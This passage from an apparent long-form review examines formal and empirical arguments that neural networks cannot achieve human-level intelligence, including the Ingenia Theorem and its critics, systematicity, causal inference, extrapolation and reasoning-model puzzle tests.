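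Furman and colleagues argue that any explanation of why deep learning works must appeal to some such property of practical tasks, because an explanation that covered every target would also cover the ones that are provably hard. Nobody has described the target for conversation or scientific research precisely enough to prove whether it has the right structure, so the theorems can't establish whether training would find a network that converses or does research as well as people do.

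## The claimed proof that learning human-like intelligence is intractable

*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) presents a hardness theorem meant to apply to human behaviour itself. It claims to "formally prove" that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is intractable, meaning that no method can do it in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

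They accept computationalism, the view that human cognition is a form of computation, so they don't deny that a machine could think, and they grant that some program behaves as people do. But they deny that anyone can find such a program by learning from data in a feasible time. They mainly argue against the belief that machine learning will inevitably produce AGI soon.

### Dr. Ingenia's task

The theorem is about a fictional engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who tries to build a human-like AI from examples of human behaviour. Each example is a pair (s, b), where s is a situation and b is something a person might do in it. The pairs come from a distribution 𝒟 of what people may do in different situations. Dr. Ingenia can sample from 𝒟 at will, and the samples contain no errors or bias. The engineer may use any learning method, including those that nobody has invented yet.

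Van Rooij and colleagues call the formal version of this task AI-by-Learning. A situation is a string of n bits. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of behaviours that people might show in situation s. Dr. Ingenia has to find a program of at most K bits for an algorithm A that satisfies

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n).

The left side is the probability that A does something human-like in a situation drawn from 𝒟. The fraction |B_s|/|B| is the probability that a behaviour picked at random would be human-like, and ε(n) is the margin by which A must beat it. The learning method only needs to find such an A with probability at least δ(n). Both ε(n) and δ(n) must be non-negligible, which means that for some fixed d they are at least 1/n^d once n is large enough.

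This is a very weak requirement. Suppose there are eight possible behaviours in any situation and two of them are human-like, so a behaviour picked at random is human-like 25 per cent of the time. With n at 1,000 and both ε and δ at 1/n, Dr. Ingenia succeeds if one training run in a thousand gives a program that is human-like 25.1 per cent of the time.

The theorem covers more than deep learning. The programming language must be able to express at least simple neural networks, logic circuits or finite-state machines, but it may also express every possible program. The systems may therefore loop, store notes or use tools.

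Real engineers work with messy data from the internet and need much better results. Van Rooij and colleagues therefore consider the real task at least as hard as Dr. Ingenia's.

### The reduction from Perfect-vs-Chance

The proof relies on an artificial problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver can draw pairs (x, y), where x is a string of n bits and y is a single bit, and receives a size limit k and a promise that one of two cases holds:

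1. Some efficient program of at most k bits always predicts y correctly from x.
2. Every program of at most k bits is right with probability at most 1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−δ)).

Here δ is a constant between 0 and 1 and is unrelated to δ(n). If δ is 1/2 and n is 10,000, the programs in the second case can beat a coin flip by at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰. The problem is to decide which case holds.

The two cases are far apart, and a few samples are enough to expose any one bad program, but there are about 2^k programs to consider, and failing to find a good one doesn't show that none exists. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that the problem is NP-hard. A fast method for it would give fast methods, possibly randomised, for all problems whose solutions are quick to check. Most complexity theorists believe that no such methods exist, but nobody has proved it, so the theorem about Dr. Ingenia is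 conditional.

The claimed proof rests on a weaker assumption than the cryptographic results on learning do, since secure codes could be impossible even if NP-hard problems are intractable. Hirahara and Nanashima's *On Worst-Case Learning in Relativized Heuristica* describes basing the hardness of learning on NP-hardness as a key challenge for decades.

Van Rooij and colleagues argue by contradiction. Suppose that some efficient method M solves AI-by-Learning. Then the following procedure solves Perfect-vs-Chance:

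1. Treat each x as a situation and each y as the human response to it. There are two possible behaviours, so chance is 1/2. Set K equal to k.
2. Run M many times, each time on fresh samples.
3. Test every program that M produces on further samples, and keep the best.
4. If the best program clearly beats chance, answer "perfect". Otherwise answer "chance".

In the first case, a good program exists, so each run of M has at least a δ(n) probability of finding one that beats chance by ε(n). If δ(n) is one in a thousand, the probability that 5,000 runs all fail is less than 1 per cent. If ε(n) is also one in a thousand, a hundred million test samples for each program are more than enough to distinguish 50.1 per cent from 50. In the second case, no program that M could produce beats chance by a detectable amount. The numbers of runs and samples grow only polynomially with n, so the procedure is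 efficient. But Perfect-vs-Chance has no efficient solution, so M cannot exist. Van Rooij and colleagues call this result the Ingenia Theorem.

They conclude from the proof that any AI system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy" that rigorous tests will always expose. They conclude the same about single capacities such as language and perception. They also argue that building a mind piece by piece would not help, because quickly learning the pieces and quickly joining them would be a quick way to learn the whole, which the proof rules out.

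Some of this would not follow even if the theorem did apply to people. Van Rooij and colleagues say that AI systems will be wrong in exponentially many situations, but a system can be wrong in exponentially many situations and still be right nearly always. There are about 10³⁰ situations of 100 bits, so a program that is right in 99.9 per cent of them is wrong in about 10²⁷. They also hold that existing systems fail to meet the theorem's low standard, which is hard to believe of written conversation. Almost all strings of 100 letters are gibberish, so the chance level is close to zero, and a chatbot that replied sensibly one time in a hundred would beat it easily. (Strictly, the standard is about what happens as n grows without limit, so no finite test could prove that a system meets it.)

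### One symbol for two distributions

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy (2024) argues that the symbol 𝒟 changes meaning during the proof. In the description of Dr. Ingenia's task, 𝒟 is the distribution of human behaviour, but in the reduction it is any distribution that a program can sample from in polynomial time. The method M was supposed to learn from examples of human behaviour, but the reduction gives it pairs from Perfect-vs-Chance, which need not have anything to do with people. M could work on the human examples and fail on these pairs, in which case there is no contradiction.

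The difference is easiest to see with the two statements side by side:

Proved: for every efficient learning method, there is some distribution that it fails to learn.

Claimed: every efficient learning method fails to learn the distribution of human behaviour.

The second statement does not follow from the first. As Guerzhoy notes, the appendix to the original paper requires M to succeed "regardless of the distribution". The proof works with that requirement, but AI-by-Learning is then a misleading name for the general problem of learning an arbitrary function from examples. Computer scientists have known since the 1980s that, under standard assumptions, some efficiently computable functions are not learnable in this sense.

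To show that something must be wrong with the proof, Guerzhoy applies it to other tasks. The only fact about people that the proof uses is that a program could generate their behaviour efficiently. One could therefore replace human behaviour with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and conclude that learning to classify them is intractable. Neural networks have classified them well since 2012. A defender could reply that the engineers were lucky with a hard problem, so Guerzhoy also considers sorting images by whether their average brightness is below or above 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. The proof would show that learning this is intractable too, although a single artificial neuron that weights all the pixels equally can do it.

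An earlier post on the forum LessWrong, *Computation complexity of AGI design*, conjectures that finding a program with a high score on a measure like Legg and Hutter's takes time exponential in the program's length. A reader raised much the same objection to it, replying that many of the arguments would apply equally to object recognition and chess, which machines already do, and asking what special property distinguishes "what humans do". The post's author conceded that a problem could be exponentially hard in general but feasible in its human-level case. The Ingenia Theorem leaves the same possibility open, because it doesn't give a value of n at which learning becomes infeasible.

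### Hard problems with easy cases

Guerzhoy compares the mistake to calling one particular satisfiability problem intractable because satisfiability is hard in general. 3-SAT, the version with three true-or-false variables in each condition, is NP-hard. With two variables in each, the problem is easy. Take the conditions

x or y
not x, or y
not y, or z.

If x is true, the second condition forces y to be true, and the third then forces z to be true, so all three conditions hold. Each choice forces a chain of values, and a solver only has to follow it. If the chain ends in a contradiction, the solver tries the opposite value for the first variable, and if that fails too, there is no solution. With three variables in each condition, fixing one may leave a choice between the other two, and the number of combinations to check can grow exponentially.

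The theorem is a worst-case result in the same way. According to Hirahara and Nanashima, the standard mathematical model of learning requires a learner to succeed on every function in a class and with every distribution of examples. Dr. Ingenia needs to succeed on only one distribution. Human behaviour may or may not have a structure that makes it easier to learn, and Guerzhoy states that nobody has shown either.

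This also undermines the claim to have found a lower bound. Van Rooij and colleagues made the task easier than the real one by allowing perfect data and a very low standard of success, but they also made it harder by requiring a method that works on every efficiently sampled distribution. Overall, it may be harder than the real task.

### What a repaired proof would need

In Guerzhoy's view, any attempt to repair the proof would first need a mathematical definition of the distribution of human behaviour. Without one, nobody can reduce a hard mathematical problem to learning that distribution. Human behaviour is highly structured, so a repair can't avoid this requirement by treating it as almost arbitrary. Pictures of the natural world have regularities at many scales, and people who play chess mostly follow the rules. Requiring that a program can sample the distribution efficiently excludes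 very little. It allows, for example, a population whose every response is a cryptographic hash of the situation, the output of what is in effect a one-way function.

Another possible repair is to find some part of real human behaviour that no efficient method can learn. People can follow instructions, so perhaps they can carry out any algorithm, including ones whose results are unpredictable. Guerzhoy points out that working memory is limited, so people do long calculations on paper. If the training data include what they write down, learning may become much easier, as it did for Magen and colleagues when their examples showed every intermediate output. If the data omit this written work, the task may be unlearnable for an uninteresting reason. For example, if someone encrypts messages with a one-time pad, a secret list of random symbols used only once, no learner could predict the encrypted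 text without the pad, but this has little to do with intelligence. It is also unclear whether people carry out arbitrary algorithms. They may use only known algorithms or close variants, and the data could then include computer code for them. This repair would therefore have to show that the unlearnable part of human behaviour matters in its own right.

The remaining obstacle Guerzhoy raises to the proof is inductive bias. Convolutional networks, which look for the same small patterns all over an image, learn from photographs much more easily than a learner with no such preference. Some other bias might suit human behaviour equally well. Guerzhoy grants that nobody knows of one that would produce AGI and that perhaps nobody ever will, but this doesn't prove that none exists.

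The problem of inductive bias extends beyond the choice of architecture. Dr. Ingenia may use any method, and van Rooij and colleagues grant that a suitable program exists, so one permitted method is to ignore the data and write out that program. Nobody knows how to do this, but the method exists and takes very little time. As long as a suitable program of feasible size exists, no theorem can show that every possible method fails when human behaviour is the only target. A theorem about a single target has to restrict the methods, as Abbe and Boix-Adserà did when they considered networks with random starting weights.

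Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that learning human-like behaviour is tractable, and agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has shown AGI to be inevitable. The rebuttal has since appeared in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that published the original paper. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) repeats the criticism and describes substantial barriers to supporting any sceptical argument about AI with a formal proof. There appears to be no published reply from van Rooij and colleagues, and no repaired version of the theorem.

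### The best case for the theorem

The theorem does refute one argument that learning will inevitably produce human-like intelligence. The argument is that human behaviour comes from an efficient program and learning methods keep improving, so some future method must be able to recover the program from enough examples. If the theorem's assumption holds, no method can do this for efficient programs in general, even with perfect data and a minimal standard of success. Anyone who expects training to succeed has to rely on some special property of human behaviour, and nobody has yet shown that it has one. Van Rooij and colleagues are right that a claim of inevitability would need an efficient procedure that is sure to work.

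They could also appeal to the generality of human thought. They describe human-level AI as able to use arbitrary beliefs to solve arbitrary new problems, and they note that people with pen and paper can in principle compute anything computable. But being able to carry out any program doesn't imply being able to learn any program from examples. And if brains are efficient computers, the theorem, like the cryptographic results, would limit people as much as machines.

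*Theory Before the Test* (van Rooij and Baggio, 2021), an earlier paper with the same lead author, suggests another way to read the theorem. Van Rooij and Baggio discuss what psychologists should do when their formal model of a mental ability turns out to be intractable. They say the model may not be wholly mistaken, but is probably too unconstrained. In their example, a model of how an animal forages becomes tractable if the animal considers at most five sites, or if every site has at least a certain amount of food. By the same reasoning, the intractability of AI-by-Learning could be a sign that its definition admits far more distributions than people could ever produce.

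### The objection from evolution

Evolution produced human intelligence without an engineer, which seems to show that the task is feasible. Guerzhoy's version of this objection supposes that human minds are the product of physical processes and that producing them is intractable if P ≠ NP. Then either P = NP, or an exponentially unlikely event happened on Earth. The second option is consistent with our existence, since observers would exist only on a planet where the event happened. Guerzhoy finds it more reasonable to doubt that P ≠ NP than to believe in such an event. But one can also reject the supposition and conclude that producing human-level minds is not intractable.

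The 2024 paper's main argument doesn't deal with evolution, but three of its authors had considered a related question earlier. In *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*, Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020) examined three theories of how people manage to think quickly enough: that the mind makes the best use of limited resources, that it has a toolbox of simple rules, and that it consists of many specialised modules. All three assume that evolution supplied the efficient design. Rich and colleagues argue that this only moves the intractability from thinking to evolving, since the theories then have to explain how evolution could find such a design.

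This is a fair demand on those theories, but it does not answer the objection. Evolution found a design that works. If a formal model implies that evolution could not have done so in the time available, the model probably describes a harder problem than the one evolution faced.

Evolution took billions of years and enormous numbers of organisms to produce human intelligence, so its success doesn't show that engineers could do the same in a few decades. It also wasn't a case of AI-by-Learning, because there were no samples of human behaviour to match. It is therefore evidence against the broad claim that creating human-level cognition is intractable, but not a direct counterexample to the claim about learning from examples.

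A growing child, who learns partly by observing other people, is closer to a counterexample. If cognition is computation, as van Rooij and colleagues assume, then a child's brain already runs a feasible method for learning human-like behaviour, and Dr. Ingenia, who may use any method, would be allowed to copy it.

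## Arguments that approximating functions is not reasoning

Most people who doubt that a neural network could be generally intelligent don't appeal to complexity theory. They argue from what a network is, and the common form of the argument runs as follows:

1. A neural network only fits a function to examples.
2. A fitted function works only near the examples.
3. Reasoning has to work on new cases, including some that are far from any example.
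4. Therefore no neural network can reason.

If this argument were sound, no network could satisfy Chollet's definition or that of Hendrycks and colleagues, because both require a system to solve problems it has not encountered before.

The first premise is true of much more than networks. In Legg and Hutter's formula, any agent's behaviour, whether a person's or a program's, is a function from everything the agent has observed and done so far to its next act, or to the probabilities of its possible next acts. A function in this sense is only a pairing of inputs with outputs, so a pocket calculator, a huge table of sums and a child with a pencil can all compute the same one.

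A critic can answer that reasoning depends on the method, so the child reasons and the table doesn't. That is sensible, but it means that calling a network a function doesn't show whether it reasons. The critic has to find out how the network computes its answers. When Nanda and colleagues did this for their small transformer, they found a procedure based on rotations, although gradient descent had only fitted the network to examples.

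The second premise is ambiguous. It could mean that a good fit to the examples doesn't guarantee correct answers far from them. That is true, but by the no-free-lunch theorem it is true of every learner, and the premise then implies only that fitting examples doesn't guarantee reasoning. The conclusion follows only if the premise means that every fitted network gives wrong answers far from its examples. That is false, since some trained controllers learned addition from very short numbers and then added very long ones.

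Stronger versions of the argument give a specific reason why networks should fail on new cases.

### Systematic thought

Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn gave one such reason in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). They observe that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. They call this property systematicity, and explain it by supposing that thoughts, like sentences, consist of parts arranged in a pattern. A mind that can form the first thought already has the parts and the pattern it needs for the second.

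A network, by contrast, could have a unit that stands for "John loves Mary" and none for "Mary loves John". Fodor and Pylyshyn argue that all minds have systematicity, which would be an accident if minds were simply networks. They allow that a network could implement a system with sentence-like structure, much as transistors implement a program, but argue that the structure, not the network, would then explain the systematicity.

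They therefore conclude that the theory that minds are networks doesn't explain systematicity, because it doesn't predict it, though some networks could still be systematic. The philosopher David Chalmers pointed out in the 1990s that an argument against all networks would go too far, because it would also rule out networks that implement a sentence-like system. The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa argued that sentence-like structure doesn't guarantee systematicity either. A mental grammar might allow "John" only as a subject and "Mary" only as an object, and a mind that used it could think "John loves Mary" but not "Mary loves John".

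In *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), the psychologist Gary Marcus describes a network that misses a simple rule. The network learns to copy binary numbers from examples that are all even, so the last digit is always 0. People who see such examples copy 1111 as 1111, but the network outputs 1110. Gradient descent changes a weight in proportion to the input it multiplies, so the weights attached to the last input, which is always 0, never change. The target for the last output unit is also always 0, so the unit learns to output 0 whatever the other digits are.

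This network is almost certain to fail, but only because each digit has its own weights. A single small network that copies every digit in turn learns from the other positions that 1 becomes 1, so it copies the last digit correctly too. Transformers share weights across positions in a similar way. Marcus concluded that minds need rules that apply to any value of a variable, and accepted that a suitably designed network could implement them.

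### Lake and Baroni's experiments

Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested recurrent networks for systematicity in *Generalization without Systematicity* (2018). Their data set, SCAN, pairs 20,910 simple commands with sequences of actions, such as "walk twice" with WALK WALK. They trained the networks on some of the commands and tested them on others.

| Commands in the test | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
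| A random fifth of all commands | 99.8% |
| Commands that need more actions than any in training | 20.8% |
| Combinations with "jump", after training on "jump" only by itself | 1.2% |

In the last test, the networks had learned what "walk twice", "run twice" and "jump" mean, but they almost never interpreted "jump twice" correctly. Marcus's *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018) cited an early version of these experiments as confirmation of Fodor and Pylyshyn's concerns.

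Five years later, Lake and Baroni reported a very different result in *Human-like Systematic Generalization through a Meta-learning Neural Network*. They used an ordinary transformer with about 1.4 million weights and no built-in symbols or grammar, but they changed the training. Each training episode used its own small invented language and gave the network some translated phrases as examples, along with new phrases to translate. Because word meanings changed between episodes, the network couldn't store them in its weights and had to infer them from the examples and combine them.

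Lake and Baroni compared the network with 25 people, who learned an invented language from 14 examples in which nonsense words stood for coloured circles. People's answers matched those of a strict rule 80.7 per cent of the time, and the network's matched 82.4 per cent of the time. The network also made some of the same kinds of mistakes as people. On SCAN, a network trained by this method made errors on fewer than 1 per cent of the "jump" combinations, but it failed on every command that needed a longer sequence than those in training.

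The experiment shows that a trained network can have one of the forms of systematicity that the 2018 networks lacked. It also supports a weaker version of the original complaint, because Lake and Baroni had to design the training to produce this ability.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

The computer scientist Judea Pearl argues that most machine learning finds associations in data, and that associations don't determine what would happen if someone intervened. Pearl distinguishes three levels of question. The first is about what we see (how likely is rain if the barometer is low?), the second is about what we do (would it rain if we forced the needle down?), and the third is about what would have happened if things had been different.

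Suppose X and Y are each 0 or 1 equally often, and they match 90 per cent of the time. In one world, X is a coin toss and Y copies it with occasional errors. In another, Y is the coin toss and X copies it. No amount of observation can distinguish the two worlds, because each combination of values is as common in one as in the other. But if someone forces X to be 1, Y will be 1 with probability 0.9 in the first world and 0.5 in the second.

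Similarly, experiments leave some questions at the third level unanswered. Suppose half of patients recover with a drug and half recover without it. The drug might do nothing, or it might cure the half who would otherwise have stayed ill and prevent the other half from recovering. A randomised trial would give the same recovery rates in both cases. But a patient who took the drug and recovered would have recovered without it in the first case and not in the second.

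Elias Bareinboim and colleagues proved in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (2022) that such gaps almost always exist. They describe a world by a structural causal model, which gives each variable as a function of its causes and random noise. A level "collapses" in a model if every other model that agrees with it on all questions at that level also agrees on all questions at the level above. According to the causal hierarchy theorem, the models in which any level collapses form a set of measure zero. A model picked at random would therefore have probability 0 of being one where observations alone settle all the effects of actions, or where experiments alone settle all questions about what would have happened.

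The theorem limits every learner, and Kevin Xia and colleagues confirmed in *The Causal-Neural Connection* (2021) that this includes neural networks. A network can represent any structural causal model of the kind they consider, but fitting the network to observations doesn't reveal the effects of actions without further assumptions, such as a diagram of which variables can influence which. People who only observed and assumed nothing would have the same difficulty.

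The theorem supports a conclusion about deep learning only if networks learn solely from passive observation, and many don't. A network trained by reinforcement learning acts and sees the results, which gives it second-level data. Language models learn mostly from text that others wrote, but much of that text reports experiments or explains causes. Pearl made this point in a 2023 interview with *Amstat News*, noting that the people who wrote the text already had causal models of the world.

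Passive training can even teach a network how to experiment. In *Passive Learning of Active Causal Strategies in Agents and Language Models* (2023), Andrew Lampinen and colleagues trained networks to imitate recordings of an expert who first experimented and then used the results. When the networks could act for themselves, they ran experiments to discover causal links that had never appeared in their training data, and then used those links.

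### What a capable agent must contain

In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (2024), Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt asked what must be true of an agent that keeps making good decisions when its environment changes. In their setting, the agent learns how the environment has changed and then chooses an act, which affects its reward but not the rest of the environment. They proved that if the agent does nearly as well as possible under a large enough set of such changes, one can reconstruct an approximate causal model of the environment from the agent's choices. If those choices are optimal, the model is exact.

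A second theorem, in *General Agents Contain World Models* (2025), by Richens and colleagues, covers agents whose acts do change the environment. Suppose that an act succeeds with unknown probability P. One can set the agent a goal that it may reach in either of two ways: by repeating the act n times with at most k successes, or by repeating it n times with more than k. The agent has to show at the start which it is aiming for. A competent agent will choose whichever is more likely, so the value of k at which it switches reveals P. If P is 0.3 and n is 100, the switch comes near 30. The error in the resulting estimate is at most

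√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

where δ measures how far the agent may fall short of the best possible success rate. With P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.075 when n is 101 and 0.0075 when n is 10,001. An agent that only has to look one step ahead needs no such model.

These theorems apply to any agent, including one whose behaviour is a fitted function. If a network is competent in the required sense, its behaviour alone is enough to work out how its environment responds to actions. Anyone who accepts that a network is this competent therefore can't also claim that it contains only associations. The theorems don't prove that any network is this competent, or that training would make it so. A sceptic can also use them to argue that a network isn't robust in Richens and Everitt's sense, by showing that no causal model can be recovered from its choices.

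### Straight lines beyond the data

The most mathematical version of the argument concerns networks of rectified linear units, which replace negative numbers with zero. With a single input x, each hidden unit contributes a line with one bend, so beyond the last bend the network's output is a straight line. A network that matches x² closely between 0 and 1 and has no bends after 1 will continue with a slope of about 2. At x = 10 it gives about 19 instead of 100.

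Bends far outside the data could prevent this, so it matters where training puts them. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proved in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* that for networks with one hidden layer, the slope along any direction away from the origin approaches a constant, and the difference shrinks in inverse proportion to the distance. The proof assumes an idealised form of training with infinitely many units and infinitely small steps. In experiments with ordinary networks of various depths and sizes, a straight line accounted for more than 99 per cent of the variation in the outputs almost as soon as the inputs left the training range. The networks extrapolated badly on squares, cosines and square roots.

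Xu and colleagues also proved that, given enough data, the network learns the true function everywhere if that function is itself linear and the training data cover every direction from the origin. Gaps in the data can prevent this. In their example, a collection of photographs shows camels only in deserts, so some combinations of features are missing.

More importantly, the straight lines are a property of one design. To find the shortest route to a place u on a map, a standard algorithm repeatedly applies the rule

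distance(u) = minimum over neighbours v of [distance(v) + length of the road from v to u].

A network that has to learn the minimum from examples extrapolates poorly to larger maps. If the designer builds the minimum into the network, training only has to find the addition inside the brackets, which is linear, and the network extrapolates well. Rewriting the inputs to include the inverse-square law had a similar effect for the motion of objects under gravity. But somebody has to know, or search for, the right operation to build in. Changing the design also helps more on some tasks than on others. *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) reports that recurrent networks with a memory tool could extrapolate to graphs of 1,000 nodes on one task but much less far on the Tower of Hanoi.

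The theorem is hard to apply to language models. A new question is usually a new combination of familiar tokens from a fixed vocabulary, and most models rescale their internal vectors to a standard size at every layer, so the question doesn't correspond to moving ever further along a straight line.

The word "near" also becomes less useful when there are many inputs. Randall Balestriero, Jérôme Pesenti and LeCun argue in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (2021) that with more than about a hundred inputs, a new example almost never falls inside the region that the training examples enclose, unless the number of training examples is exponentially large. If interpolation means staying inside that region, networks that classify new photographs correctly are extrapolating. A critic who means something else by "near" needs to define it independently of whether the network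 succeeds.

### "The Illusion of Thinking"

A much-discussed Apple paper, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025), tested how far reasoning models can go beyond familiar cases. These models write a long chain of thought before they answer. The paper used four puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The other puzzles involve swapping rows of checkers, taking mutually distrustful pairs across a river and rearranging stacks of blocks.

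Shojaee and colleagues tested models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, mostly with 25 attempts at each puzzle size, and used a simulator to check every move. On the smallest puzzles, models without long reasoning did as well as the reasoning models or better. The reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, but beyond some size all the models scored close to zero. Near that point, the reasoning models also began to write less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Supplying a correct algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi didn't help. Claude solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, almost every time, but failed a river-crossing puzzle with three pairs, which takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger river-crossing puzzles are rare on the web and that the models had seen few of them.

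Critics replied that some of the tests were unfair. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) argues that the Tower of Hanoi test did not separate reasoning from the labour of writing out every move. Fifteen disks take 32,767 moves, which at ten tokens a move is about five times the experiment's limit of 64,000 tokens. In preliminary tests, models were highly accurate when asked instead to write a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) points out that some of the original river-crossing puzzles had no solution, because a boat for three people is too small for six or more pairs.

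Shojaee and colleagues responded with a revised version that removed the river puzzles with six or more pairs and the towers with more than 12 disks but kept their main conclusion. The models usually made their first mistake long before they could have run out of space, at around move 40 of 255 with eight disks and within about the first 100 of 1,023 moves with ten. Shojaee and colleagues also object that programs for the Tower of Hanoi are probably in the training data, so a model could write one from memory.

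The early mistakes rule out the output limit as the main cause of failure at those sizes. But a model that cannot reason and one that reasons with occasional slips would both fail on long puzzles, so the experiment doesn't distinguish well between them.

### Small errors over many moves

Suppose that a system knows the right method and makes each move correctly 99.9 per cent of the time, independently of the others.

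| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% |

Accuracy collapses when a few disks are added, although the method stays the same. The table is too simple to match the real models. If the error rate were constant, a model that typically makes a mistake by move 40 on the larger puzzles would also often fail the 31-move puzzle, but Claude hardly ever did.

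Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, offer a better explanation. They suppose that attention always gives a little weight to irrelevant tokens. These small errors build up together as the task gets longer, and the model chooses a wrong token once the total crosses a threshold. Their formula for accuracy has two adjustable numbers, a noise rate r and the number q of directions in which the model can plausibly go wrong. When q is 2, it reduces to

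accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(r·c²))

where c is the length of the task. With r = 0.00001, accuracy is almost 100 per cent at a length of 100, 67 per cent at 300 and about 10 per cent at 1,000.

Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight tasks with about 200,000 prompts to three models. One task was a version of the Tower of Hanoi in which the prompt specified which disk to move at each step. Accuracy fell as it had in the Apple experiment, and the formula fitted the fall closely. The formula failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, but worked once the prompt required a particular method, which suggests that the model had been switching between methods. A good fit from a formula with two adjustable numbers doesn't prove that attention causes the fall in accuracy. More direct support comes from multiplication, where labelling each digit with its place in the number helped the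 model find the right tokens and made it more accurate.

If small errors are the problem, a system that corrects them should be able to go much further. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, split the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks into 1,048,575 single moves. For each move, a program asked a language model repeatedly until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If each answer is correct with probability p and there is only one rival answer, the right one wins with probability

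1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

With p = 0.99 and no voting, a million correct moves in a row are practically impossible. Requiring a lead of three votes raises the chance of a perfect solution to about 34 per cent, and requiring a lead of four raises it to about 99 per cent. The system solved the whole puzzle without a mistake, using fairly small non-reasoning models.

People had already divided the task into steps, so the result is evidence about carrying out a plan, not finding one. The system also includes an ordinary program that keeps track of the state and counts the votes. The result still shows that an unreliable network can be part of a reliable system, as people can when they check one another's work.

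Later models have passed some of the original limits. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models on nine puzzles at increasing levels of difficulty. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro reliably solved the river puzzle at every level, while weaker models often failed from the second level. On the Tower of Hanoi, only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 got through the fourth level. Every model failed the hardest water-jug puzzles, which involve measuring an exact amount of water using jugs of fixed sizes. Stronger models have since replaced several of those tested.

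Utsho and colleagues infer from the sudden drops that the models rely on brittle shortcuts, because genuine algorithmic reasoning should get worse gradually. But they note that if each step is correct with probability p, a solution of L steps succeeds with probability about p^L. In the Tower of Hanoi, each extra disk roughly doubles L, so even a correct method will produce a sudden drop. Their stronger evidence is that success on one puzzle didn't carry over to others. For example, GPT-5 Pro was the best model on logic problems but failed a Tower of Hanoi level that DeepSeek V3.2 passed.

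### From "thus far" to "regardless of scale"

In 2018 Marcus was careful not to claim too much from such failures. The headings in the paper's list of problems describe deep learning "thus far", and Marcus granted that with infinite data and computing power there might be little need for any other technique. The evidence came from particular systems. A network that had mastered the video game Breakout failed when researchers moved the paddle slightly. Sixteen models that answered questions about a passage fell from an average of 75 per cent correct to 36 per cent when someone added one irrelevant sentence. Marcus's conclusion that deep learning needs other techniques alongside it to reach general intelligence is a prediction that could turn out to be right.

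Sublime (2024), in *The AI Race*, goes further and attributes the limits to the "inherent nature" of deep networks. One example is AlphaStar, a program that beat expert players at the strategy game StarCraft II but couldn't adapt to unfamiliar maps, which even weak human players can do. This is good evidence about AlphaStar, but extending it to the nature of networks would require showing that no other design or training could remove the problem. Networks went from almost complete failure to almost complete success on the "jump" test in five years, which is a reason not to assume this.

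*Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (Bui, 2025) makes the strongest claim, that artificial general intelligence cannot emerge from current kinds of neural network "regardless of scale". Bui calls these networks "static function approximators" that lack the structure intelligence needs. Bui is right that the universal approximation theorem doesn't show that neural networks can be intelligent, but this is not a good argument that they can't be.

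Bui also objects that the theorem covers only smooth, continuous functions, but the version that the paper quotes covers discontinuous ones too. Even if the theorem did not cover some functions, a neural network might still be able to represent them.

The argument depends mostly on the word "static". A network's weights usually stay fixed after training, which rules out long-term memory unless the system can store notes. But fixed weights don't imply fixed behaviour. With an external memory, Schuurmans's language model could run any program without changing its weights.

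Bui also appeals to the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which someone who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. Even if he was right, his argument applies to every program, not just to neural networks. Searle also assumed that the answers are good, so his argument can't show that a network would fail a definition of general intelligence based on performance.

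Bui makes an exception for online learning, in which a model keeps updating its weights while it works. Such a model can have the same layers and use the same gradient descent as a static one, so a network is static because of how people choose to run it, not because of a limit on what networks can be.

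## Arguments about brains, physics and Gödel's theorem

The simulation theorems show that a network with a loop and enough memory can run any program, but they don't show that a generally intelligent program is possible. The usual argument that one is possible comes from physics. A human brain is a physical object, so a program that simulated one closely enough should be as intelligent as the person whose brain it simulated. Two arguments oppose this reasoning. One is that nobody could ever obtain an adequate model of a brain. The other is that a theorem of Kurt Gödel's proves that minds can do something no program can.

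### Simulating a brain

The physical argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The human brain is a finite physical system.
2. A computer can simulate any finite physical system as closely as wished.
3. A close enough simulation of a brain, with suitable inputs and outputs, would behave as a person does.
4. A neural network with a loop and enough memory can run any program, including this simulation.
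5. Therefore some neural network could do what a brain does.

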